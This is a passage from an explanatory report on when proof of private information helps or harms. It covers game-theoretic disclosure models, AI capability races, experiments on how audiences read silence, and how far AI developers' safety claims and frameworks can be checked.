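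Sometimes the agreed answer itself reveals something else. For example, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village at the foot of a mountain, along its left and bottom sides. The village's warriors are camped somewhere above, and the higher the camp, the tougher the warriors. An enemy wants to land its paratroopers close to the camp, while the village wants them to land as far from the houses as possible.

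The village can prove any fact it likes about the camp, but in the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, only villages with tough enough warriors do so. Villages with camps lower down stay silent. Some of these camps are near the left side and others near the bottom, so the enemy's best single guess lies between them, higher up the mountain. This helps the silent villages because the paratroopers land farther from the houses. About 62 percent of villages stay silent, and all of them end up fighting.

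Similarly, if a state proves that its AI can break into a particular kind of network, its rival could learn which networks to repair. An AI inspector can keep the details secret, but it can't report the capability without revealing that it exists.

If both sides came to trust an AI inspector, a developer could no longer justify its silence by saying that proof would expose its secrets. But it could still claim not to trust the inspector, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was sincere.

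### Disclosure on conditions

The other way to deal with exposure is conditional disclosure, in which the sender reveals its secrets only if the other side has already bound itself to agreed conduct. In the war example, B could let the inspectors see everything if A had committed to offering a strong B 0.7 and leaving the bunker alone. The payoffs when B is strong are:

| Arrangement | B gets | A gets |
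|---|---|---|
| No inspection, so they fight | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Inspection that also reveals the bunker | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Inspection that reports only B's strength | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Inspection after A has committed itself | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Conditional disclosure leaves both countries better off than war. Unlike an inspection that reports only strength, it also gives country B a positive reason to disclose when B is strong.

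DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a theorem showing that many different agreements can hold in equilibrium. They show that an outcome is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the parties must be able to bring it about through some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's private information. Second, each party, whatever its type, must expect at least as much as it could secure for itself if the others shared their secrets with one another, hid them from it and did their best to hold its payoff down. Efficient outcomes, in which no party could do better without another doing worse, are possible in equilibrium as long as they meet the second condition.

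The theorem relies on what DiGiovanni and Clifton call commitment devices. A device, which could be a contract or a computer program, reads the other parties' devices and then determines what its owner discloses and does. Each party submits a device with the same basic rule. If everyone else has submitted the agreed device, the device discloses its owner's type and carries out its owner's part of the plan. If someone has submitted a different device, it discloses nothing to that party and punishes them.

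A party that submits the wrong device therefore gets no more than it could have secured against the others' punishment. The agreed plan gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to deviate. A weak B also can't get the better offer by pretending to be strong, because A's device offers 0.7 only for proof of strength. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but not proof, so it couldn't support a deal that gave a weak B a reason to lie.

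The devices also have to avoid a deadlock in which each party waits for the other to disclose first. The devices in the theorem do this by checking which device the other party has submitted, rather than predicting what it will do. This makes them so rigid that two devices with identical behavior but different code would punish each other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that looks at how the other programs behave, checking whether they would disclose and cooperate. This requires checking what those programs would do in response, and so on. To stop the checks from going on forever, the program has a small chance ε of disclosing and cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes all copies of the program do this at the same moment.

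The small chance of unconditional cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff anyone can get is u, a party can gain at most u[1/(1 − ε)² − 1] by using a different program. With u = 1 and ε = 1 percent, that is about 0.02. The program may also sometimes disclose a secret to a party that then cheats, which could be a serious problem if the secret is valuable enough.

The theorem establishes which agreements are possible, but not which one the parties will choose. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's agreement, B gets 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. If A thinks the two are equally likely, A gets 0.5 on average, the same as it would get by making the low offer and sometimes fighting. Giving a strong B 0.65 and a weak B 0.25 would raise A's average to 0.55 and still leave either type of B better off than without an agreement. Each side has reason to hold out for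 the split it prefers, so negotiations could still break down.

### What would the other side have to promise?

Conditional disclosure requires strong commitment. After A learns where the bunker is, it must still be unable to attack the bunker, even though it would gain 0.05 by breaking its promise. B must also be able to verify that the device A has presented really controls what A will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems today have this degree of transparency and commitment, and they present their result as an ideal to work towards.

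Fearon's second cause of war was that states can't reliably commit to a bargain. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states could change their incentives enough when survival is at stake. Conditional disclosure would solve the information problem only for states that had already largely solved the commitment problem.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a single party usually finds it much harder to bind itself to a conditional promise than to an unconditional one, probably because the promised behaviour is more complex. Most conditional commitments in society may instead need the consent of several parties. A treaty is one example, but its parties still need some way to enforce it.

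AI systems might find it easier to make commitments if they could read each other's code. But according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, today's neural networks lack the elegant designs that early discussions of AI safety often assumed other intelligent systems could understand. A network's commitments may be spread across billions of numbers, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could read each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that requiring parties to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. Revealing the code could also expose the secrets that a party wants to protect.

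DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that two AI agents could each put a copy of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code and report what each agent's device had decided to do and disclose, but they couldn't act outside the box. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it. The agents wouldn't need a mediator, but both would have to trust the box.

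A weaker kind of commitment may be enough in some cases. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards. The simplest is a promise not to take a particular action. Two parties can also make such promises conditional on each other's. If A promised to leave the bunker alone, B would soon find out whether A had.

A could back up this promise with a deposit that it loses if it attacks. The deposit only has to exceed the 0.05 that A would gain from attacking, even though B would lose 0.15. If B could trace only half of A's attacks back to it, for instance because A might use anonymous saboteurs, the deposit would have to exceed 0.1. Someone both countries trust would also have to hold the money.

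Deposits work less well for many AI secrets, because outsiders can't easily see whether someone has misused a secret. A developer that learns a rival's training method during an inspection and later uses it can claim to have discovered it independently. A promise not to attack a data centre is much easier to check. A sealed AI inspector is therefore better suited to protecting training methods, while conditional disclosure may be good enough for data centre locations.

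The two could also work together. The sealed computer could hold B's proof until A had signed the agreement and paid its deposit, and erase the proof if A refused. If the computer was secure, B would then risk nothing by going first. But if the proof included the bunker's location, B would still depend on A to keep its promise after the computer released the proof.

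## Can unraveling leave the parties worse off?

Senders may disclose even when disclosure does no good. In the five-score example, unraveling left the total unchanged and only moved money from weak developers to strong ones. The total can change when the audience does more than pay a price, for example when it decides whether to attack or how many corners to cut in a race.

### A weak defender loses its cover

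Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, constructed a game in which a well-meaning AI makes the party it serves much worse off by being able to prove the truth. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses how to respond. Both sides' payoffs depend on the defender's type and the attacker's choice:

| Attacker's choice | Payoff to a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against it | Payoff to a weak defender | Attacker's payoff against it |
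|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |

If nobody can prove the defender's type, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack, so it launches the minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose an AI knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and wants the best for the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. But the attacker can then infer that a defender is weak if its AI offers no proof. The attacker launches a major attack on the weak defender, who gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises by only 1, from 1.5 to 2.5.

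The defender would do better on average if the AI always stayed silent. But once the AI knows that the defender is strong, it can gain 1 for the defender by speaking up. The attacker knows this, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. An AI serving a weak defender can't prevent this by speaking up, because proof of weakness would also bring a major attack.

A binding commitment to silence would solve the problem if the defender made it before anyone knew its type. At that point silence is worth 2 and disclosure −3.5, so any defender would choose silence. A later commitment would fail because strong defenders would refuse to make it, and the attacker would know that those who agreed were weak.

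*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes a proposal for this kind of commitment. If a president keeps a diary and refuses to release it during a scandal, the public will assume it contains something damaging. James Miller and Lixin Gao therefore suggested encrypting officials' diaries so that even the officials couldn't open them during their lifetimes. A state could similarly agree to a ban on inspections before it knew how its AI programme would turn out. Such a ban would be hard to enforce for capabilities that a state can prove just by using them.

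Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to make their point, so their result shows that disclosure can do this much harm, not that it often does. But the loss doesn't have to be as large as 10 for disclosure to do harm. With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure lowers the defender's average payoff whenever a major attack leaves a weak defender with less than 1.

Silence can also protect a weak party if different weaknesses call for different attacks. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. Public information helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two, but the attacker needs a different move in each of those. An AI that reveals only the situations that favour the defender raises the defender's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. When the AI is silent, the attacker can rule out those two situations but still doesn't know which move to make.

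### Racing against a rival you can see

Disclosure can also hurt both sides. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has some level of capability and chooses how safely to work, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.75, there is a 25 percent chance of a disaster that hits both states.

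The effect of disclosure depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. Suppose the better performer always wins, each state thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If each state knows only its own capability, each state in the model chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, whatever its rival's capability.

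If capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because its rival could give up all safety to catch up. A leader with a capability of 1.5 can be completely safe against a rival with 0.4, because it is 1.1 ahead. Against a rival with 1.4, it is only 0.1 ahead, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Across all possible pairs, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public.

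In a less decisive race, luck matters more and cutting corners gains less, so states that know they are closely matched become much more careful. When capabilities are private, weak states that fear they are behind still take risks, and luck sometimes lets them win. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example in which public information is safer when their measure of decisiveness is below 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.5 still wins about 95 percent of the time, so public information can help even when the better performer usually wins.

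They expect races to be less decisive early on or in a new field, and more decisive near the end. If so, proof of AI capability might reduce risk early in a race and increase it later. One of their historical examples is Sputnik. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American programme. The launch revealed a close rival, and the United States sped up and put its own satellite into orbit four months later.

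Cheap inspection would also help states learn about their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is at least as safe when states don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners is worthwhile. But in other conflicts, knowing more about oneself can help. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) studies two rivals who escalate until one concedes or disaster strikes. If two evenly matched rivals both learn more precisely what winning is worth to them, peace becomes more likely, because a rival that finds it has little to gain concedes sooner. In one example, the chance of peace rises from 80 to 87 percent.

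### Is disclosure still voluntary?

Peppet worried about people who would rather keep their information private. The American insurer Progressive offered drivers up to 25 percent off their premiums if they let a device monitor their driving. The offer was voluntary, but as careful drivers sign up, an insurer has more reason to suspect the rest. An executive whose company was installing iris scanners across Leon, Mexico, expected similar pressure there, saying that opting out "actually puts more of a flag on you".

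The same can happen to a developer with an average score. Suppose that almost every developer in the five-score example would lose nothing by disclosing, but one with a score of 3 would lose 1.5 because an inspection would expose its customers' data. If no developer could prove its score, this one would receive 3. Once the others disclose, it would receive only about 1 by staying silent, so it freely chooses to disclose and keeps 1.5, half of what it would have received if proof were impossible.

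Peppet considered legal rules against asking for information, disclosing it, and using it. Rules against asking rarely work, because people with good news volunteer it. Rules against disclosing can work, and the United States has one that covers bank examinations. If healthy banks could publish their results, customers would leave the weaker ones, including some that could have recovered with help. Peppet thought rules against using information were the most promising. For example, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars insurers from using genetic information, so people with good test results have less to gain by sharing them.

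Small AI developers could benefit from some of these limits. A government could tell its purchasing departments not to hold a missing certificate against a company that couldn't afford an inspection, although private customers could still do so. A regulator could also keep a bad result confidential while the developer fixed the fault, as long as the regulator could stop people from using the model in the meantime.

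Permanently hiding bad results is harder to defend. Peppet expected legislators to have less sympathy for people hiding bad behaviour than for those hiding traits they were born with, and a faulty safeguard is more like bad behaviour than an inborn trait. Subsidising inspections would help small developers without hiding the results from their customers.

Weaker states would find it harder to get such protection. No authority can stop a strong state from demonstrating its AI, or stop a rival's generals from using what they learn about a weak state. A weak state might still bargain for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Whether rivals can avoid a race this way depends partly on the gap between them.

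Some parties would also oppose any limit on disclosure. If all five developers had to stay silent, those with a 1 or a 2 would gain at the expense of those with a 4 or a 5. Peppet pointed out that the people who benefit from disclosure are likely to include the powerful and well educated, who can lobby for it.

### What proof can prevent

In the earlier war example, a strong country B could have prevented a war by proving its strength. A weak B would have been no worse off, because A was already making the low offer.

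Proof can also stop a state from racing against a rival it overestimates. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the overestimate can explain only part of the build-up.

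It is also unclear whether a state that knows it is behind will hold back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. This finding was exploratory, made after the preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the study's two fullest analyses. The gap between players also stayed small, at most 2.5 steps after five rounds, so a losing player could still hope to catch up.

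Openness may be more useful when rivals can keep responding to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, where the risk of a shared disaster grows as AI capability gets further ahead of safety. Both may slow down if the risk is high enough, but this restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model.

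For example, suppose safety research lets both firms advance at only half their maximum speed. If one firm secretly works at full speed for six months before its rival finds out, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If the rival can find out after one month, the lead is only half a month, so cheating is less tempting.

Disclosure can also reward safety work. Suppose a developer could spend 0.5 on safeguards that make its model worth 1 more to buyers. If buyers can't check the safeguards, they won't pay more for them, so the developer saves 0.5 by skipping the work. If the developer can prove the improvement, the price rises by 1 and it gains 0.5 overall. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that without such proof, AI firms have more reason to invest in looking trustworthy than in being trustworthy. Proof to buyers won't be enough to reward safeguards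 that mainly protect other people, since buyers may not be willing to pay for them.

### What decides the balance?

Much depends on what the audience would do if it couldn't tell strong senders from weak ones. The attacker in the game of Mattsson and colleagues behaves differently if the chance that the defender is strong changes, even though the payoffs stay the same:

| Chance that the defender is strong | Attacker's choice without proof | Defender's average without proof | Defender's average if strong defenders prove it |
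|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Major attack | −8 | −7.4 |
| 50% | Minor attack | 2 | −3.5 |
| 80% | No attack | 3 | 0.4 |

At 20 percent, the attacker treats every defender as weak, so proof protects strong defenders and leaves weak ones no worse off. At 50 percent, uncertainty makes the attacker cautious, which protects weak defenders until strong ones disclose. At 80 percent, disclosure would also do harm, but it need not happen, because a strong defender is already safe and gains nothing from proof.

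For AI, this suggests that proof is most useful when an audience already fears the worst, for instance when a state is about to attack a rival's data centres because it believes the rival is close to a decisive lead. Proof is most dangerous when an attacker is holding back because it doesn't know who is weak.

Whether disclosure leaves rivals in a technology race worse off depends on the size of the gap it reveals and on what they can do once they know it. Proof that two states are nearly level is dangerous if they can respond only by cutting corners on safety. But if they can monitor each other and slow down together, the same proof could help them agree on a safe pace.

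The balance also depends on whether weak senders can improve. A developer with poor safeguards can fix them, and the prospect of disclosure gives it a reason to do so. A regulator could strengthen this effect by announcing inspections early enough for developers to make repairs. But if a small state lacks the chips and money to catch up, disclosure would expose its weakness without helping it become stronger.

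## Do real audiences treat silence as bad news?

A weak party loses the protection of silence only if its audience draws the right conclusion from that silence. The theory assumes that audiences do. In laboratory games and real markets, people are usually somewhat suspicious of silence, but less than the theory assumes.

### Laboratory games

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information to an audience, which then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many people in the audience were not sceptical enough about missing information. The senders who hid bad news seem to have understood this quite well, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the audience to respond, and their expectations were accurate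 on average.

The simple model with types between 0 and 1 gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose proof is free and every sender has evidence, but a share n of the audience never wonders why evidence is missing and values a silent sender at 0.5. The rest reason correctly and value it at t/2, where t is again the disclosure threshold. This gives

t = 0.5n + (1 − n)t/2, and therefore t = n/(1 + n).

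If a quarter of the audience is credulous, the bottom 20 percent of senders stay silent, the same share as with a disclosure cost of 0.1. Cheaper verification can't get these senders to disclose, because proof is already free in the credulous-audience case.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured the audience's mistakes in a game with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew lettered balls from it. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were As and 10 percent were Ds, and the yellow urn had the reverse. The sender saw the urn's colour and the drawn balls, and could hide balls but not fake them. The audience then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and the audience earned more when it was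 accurate.

In the simplest version, the sender had one ball. If the audience had assumed the worst about silence, only senders with a D would have had no reason to show their ball, so senders would have shown at least 78 percent of the balls they drew. They showed 66 percent. After silence, the audience's guesses were about 10 percentage points too high, given how senders behaved. When the audience saw a ball, its guesses were only 5 points too high.

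This gives a very rough value for n. If only senders with a D had stayed silent, the correct guess after silence would have been 18 percent. An average error of 10 points would then result if about three in ten people guessed 50 percent and everyone else guessed correctly. In the model above, an n of three in ten would keep roughly the bottom quarter of senders silent. The true n could be lower, because the audience also guessed too high when it saw the ball, or higher, because some senders hid balls better than a D.

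Feedback didn't solve the problem, even though everyone learned the urn's colour and which balls the sender had held after every round. The results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, so the audience had time to learn. In many versions of the game it did become more sceptical, but it was still too optimistic at the end. Perhaps this is because the evidence was noisy. A silent sender sometimes did have the red urn, so a credulous guess was sometimes right.

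### Hand-picked evidence

In other versions of the game, the sender had 50 balls and could show only one, much like a developer choosing which test results to publish. A yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 percent of the time, so an A means almost nothing if every sender shows its best ball. The audience partly understood this, and its average guess after seeing an A was 82 percent when the sender had one ball and 64 percent when the sender had 50. But with 50 balls, guesses were still about 10 points too high on average.

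The audience's errors were therefore about as large when it saw hand-picked evidence as when it saw nothing. Farina and colleagues conclude that hand-picking did more damage overall, because senders with many balls almost always had something good to show and rarely stayed silent. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) interpret both experiments as evidence that audiences are sceptical, but not sceptical enough.

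Some senders were more honest than the theory predicts. In the one-ball version, Farina and colleagues classed 18 percent of senders as "deception averse". These senders showed good balls when the urn was red but tended to withhold them when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. Their silence was informative, which weakens the case for compulsory disclosure.

The researchers simulated a rule that forced every sender to show its ball. They measured how closely guesses tracked the urn's colour, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). The score stayed at 0.32 if the audience behaved as before, and rose only to 0.34 if it interpreted the balls correctly on average. The rule would improve guesses more if fewer senders were honest.

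Senders may also disclose because they overestimate the audience's scepticism. In an experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information. They thought the audience would be suspicious if they disclosed one attribute and hid the other, but the audience was no more sceptical than when senders could disclose only one. A mistaken fear of suspicion can therefore sustain unraveling, at least until senders discover the mistake.

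### Films, food labels and restaurants

Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until its release. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) note that these films tend to be of below-average quality, so moviegoers should take the absence of reviews as a warning. But in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), they found that among 1,303 widely released films, withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 percent more US box-office revenue. Fans also tended to be disappointed by these films, as we would expect if some had overestimated them.

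Studios don't choose at random which films to withhold from critics, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, offers some evidence against this. It found a 15 percent gain in the domestic market but none in foreign markets or DVD sales, where buyers would usually have had time to read reviews. If the withheld films had been more popular than their reviews suggested, they should have done better there too.

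Studios withheld only 7 percent of films from critics in the earlier sample, which is odd if hiding a bad film is profitable. The draft suggests that studios thought moviegoers were more sophisticated than they were. Studios may also have withheld only the films that stood to gain most from it. Silence about an AI model's safety could last for years, much longer than silence about a film, which ends when the first reviews appear.

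Disclosure laws also help test how buyers interpret silence. If shoppers already assumed the worst about a product without a label, a compulsory label could not lower their opinion of it. Farina and colleagues cite studies of food labels by Mathios (2000) and of restaurant hygiene grades by Jin and Leslie (2003) as evidence that sellers conceal more than the theory predicts. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) summarise findings that when nutrition labels were voluntary, sellers of better products disclosed but sellers of worse ones often didn't. Compulsory labels shifted demand. Prominent hygiene grades sent more customers to restaurants with better grades, and restaurants improved their practices.

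A shift in demand after disclosure becomes compulsory doesn't by itself prove that buyers had overrated silent sellers. In the model with a disclosure cost of 0.2, buyers correctly value silent sellers at 0.2 on average, but those sellers' types range from 0 to 0.4. A compulsory label would move customers from the worst of these sellers to the better ones, even though buyers had made no mistake. To show that buyers had overrated silent sellers, a study would need to find that those sellers as a group lost customers once they had to disclose.

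The evidence from health care is less direct. Publicised ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined, according to Erlei and colleagues, but this shows only that people respond to ratings they can see. Farina and colleagues mention that when heart surgery results were published, providers began avoiding high-risk patients, and sicker patients did worse. An AI developer that had to publish its model's failure rate could similarly turn away customers with difficult tasks.

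### Choosing among AI systems

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people choose AI systems when they know little about them. Participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a skin image showed signs of cancer or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and poor ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor.

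Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, but a third of the poor systems scored as well as the good ones. In a benchmark group with nine poor systems, 30 participants also saw a measure of data quality that identified the one good system with certainty.

The researchers decided what each group saw, so no seller chose to stay silent and participants had no reason to treat a missing score as suspicious. The experiment therefore tests how people use information about AI systems, not whether sellers would reveal it.

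Participants delegated less when more systems were poor, but they adjusted too little. In the groups without full information, they delegated 60 percent of decisions when three systems were poor, 48 percent when six were, and 33 percent when nine were. With nine poor systems, a system picked at random was right only 22.5 percent of the time, much worse than a coin toss. As in the urn game, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but not far enough. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

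Accuracy scores didn't make participants delegate more, but they did help them choose better systems:

| Poor systems out of ten | Good systems among those with a high score | Extra correct decisions per ten, compared with names only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

A partial disclosure rule therefore helps less when many poor products can pass the same test.

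With full information and nine poor systems, participants got about three more decisions in ten right than with names alone. They could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time, but they delegated only 58 percent of decisions. The researchers estimate that this cost them about 20 percent of what they could have earned. Participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. The benchmark group was also small.

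Buyers who underuse a proven product reduce the reward for disclosure, but most of that reward remained here, so a seller of a good system would still have a strong reason to prove its quality. If participants had known only the systems' names, they would have spread about a third of their decisions over ten systems, or roughly 3 percent each. They gave more than half to the one system they could identify as good.

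### When the audience misreads the evidence

The audience mistakes discussed so far are about silence, and they discourage disclosure. Mistakes about the evidence itself can encourage it, as in Bertomeu and colleagues' model of noisy information processing, where the audience allows for its own errors.

The five-score example shows why this can encourage disclosure. Suppose proof costs 1.4. If every buyer reads reports accurately, only developers with a 4 or a 5 disclose. Buyers then pay a silent developer 2, while a developer with a 3 who disclosed would keep only 1.6 after paying for proof.

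Now suppose that half of the buyers read the report carefully, while the other half notice only that it exists and pay the average score of the developers who disclose. If developers with scores of 4 and 5 disclose, that average is 4.5. A developer with a 3 that discloses would then get 3 from careful buyers and 4.5 from careless ones, an average of 3.75. After the 1.4 cost of disclosing, it keeps 2.35, which is more than the 2 it would get by staying silent, so it discloses. Buyers now pay silent developers 1.5, and careless buyers pay 4 to those that disclose. A developer with a 2 can keep 1.6 by disclosing, so it discloses too, and only a developer with a 1 stays silent.

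More developers disclose, but buyers learn less from each report because half of them can't tell a 2 from a 5. Bertomeu and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why companies pay for environmental and social ratings that critics consider expensive and unreliable. A company without a rating looks bad, while a mediocre company with one gets some of the credit that better companies deserve. A certificate that an AI model has "passed inspection" could become popular for the same reason, especially if buyers don't check what the inspection covered.

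The effect of noise depends on how much disclosure there already is. When there are two equilibria, more noise increases disclosure in the one where few companies disclose and reduces it in the one where most do. Making reports easier to read could therefore increase or reduce disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that a company that sets the noise level before learning its own type prefers a noisy system, so developers may not be the best people to design their own reports.

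### Would experts do better?

Intelligence agencies, regulators and large customers might interpret silence better than students and moviegoers do, but the evidence is thin. Two medical studies that Erlei and colleagues describe suggest expertise helps only sometimes. Radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its signal was certain, but didn't update their beliefs properly when it was uncertain. Endoscopists, who examine patients' insides with a camera, rationally combined AI advice with their own judgement. Both studies tested how experts use advice, and neither tested what they conclude when information is missing.

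We can only guess how regulators and intelligence agencies would interpret silence about AI. A regulator that deals with the same companies every year, and later learns what they were hiding, gets the kind of repeated feedback that seems to make people more sceptical. An intelligence agency has strong reasons to consider the worst case, but it may not learn for decades, if ever, whether it was right about a rival's secret programme.

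An agency could also be too sceptical. In the simple model with free disclosure, if 90 percent of senders have evidence, a silent sender is worth 0.24 on average. If the audience instead assumed that every silent sender was worth 0, all senders with evidence would disclose. Only senders without evidence would stay silent, and their average type is 0.5. An agency this suspicious would therefore see all the available evidence, but it would badly misjudge a state that had none.

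AI assistants might help ordinary buyers by listing the standard tests that a developer hasn't reported and estimating what the omissions imply. Neither the urn game nor the experiment with simulated AI systems tested this. The second gives some reason to doubt that buyers would listen to an assistant's warning, because participants made 42 percent of decisions themselves when a system they knew to be better was available. Still, developers might disclose more if they merely believed that buyers had such help and would listen to it.

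Another option is to design the process so that the audience doesn't need to be sceptical. Cao and Sun model an audience that averages whatever evidence it sees, and two advocates who want to push that average in opposite directions. Suppose a fifth of all test results are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. Each advocate controls half of the tests, with the same mix of results. If one releases only its 9s and the other only its 4s, the audience sees four 4s for every 9 and still arrives at an average of 5.

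If withheld results leave empty slots, the audience sees one 9 for every four 4s, and the average is correct. If the advocates can fill the empty slots by giving more prominence to their favourite results, the two numbers get equal weight and the average rises to 6.5. A public panel could apply this to AI safety by registering a fixed set of tests, dividing them between a developer and a critic, and leaving a blank wherever either side withholds a result. The method works only if the critic has access to its share of the tests, and a developer with an unreleased model may not be willing to give that access.

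## Do AI developers disclose as the theory predicts?

If disclosure among AI developers unraveled, those with the best results would publish first, in a form outsiders could check, and the others would follow in order, from better results to worse. Developers that still said nothing would lose customers, investors or the trust of regulators.

Developers publish a lot, and in September 2026 some of them promised outsiders far more access than before. But disclosure counts as unraveling only if it spreads because staying silent makes a developer look bad. A developer may also disclose because a law requires it, because it has promised to, or because a scandal has left it little to hide.

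### Can outsiders check what developers publish?

Readers mostly can't verify AI developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tested this for 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators and found that about 13, or 21 percent, were directly verifiable. The main problems with the others were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and a lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat it.

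The claims may well be true, and they are more credible than pure cheap talk because a company that lies about its products risks a lawsuit. But cost can hardly explain ambiguous wording or an incomplete description, since a developer need only replace "performs strongly" with a number and list the instructions and attempts it used. If readers treated a vague claim as sceptically as Grossman's customers treated "at least six apples", developers with good results would provide these details. They have less reason to do so if readers accept the claim as it stands.

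Access is harder to give, because a developer that publishes its test questions lets others train on them. An AI inspector could help by rerunning the test in private.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. It counts claims that developers chose to make, so it doesn't measure what they withheld. A developer with three well-documented good results would do well on the audit even if it had hidden ten bad ones.

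Reproducing a developer's test results may also not be enough to verify its conclusion that a model is safe to release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. The AI companies agree that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

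### Twelve safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

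A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying commitments its rivals had already published, and the median company could have tripled its score. A developer can't easily call a commitment impractical after a competitor has made it. If silence on these points hurt developers, we would expect more copying.

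The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the other industries have had decades of practice. A framework also describes what a company intends, and the company may do more or less than that. But vague commitments make it hard to tell, and customers can't punish a company for breaking a commitment if they don't know whether it did. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in commitments about major decisions such as pausing development, and some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

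The frameworks therefore look like partial unraveling, since a leading developer might be embarrassed to have no framework but apparently isn't embarrassed to have a vague one.

### Early promises of access

Developers had offered outsiders direct access to their models well before 2026. In 2023, leading developers pledged to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after release, but outsiders didn't know whether it had also shared them beforehand. A public register of the kind described earlier would have shown whether it had.

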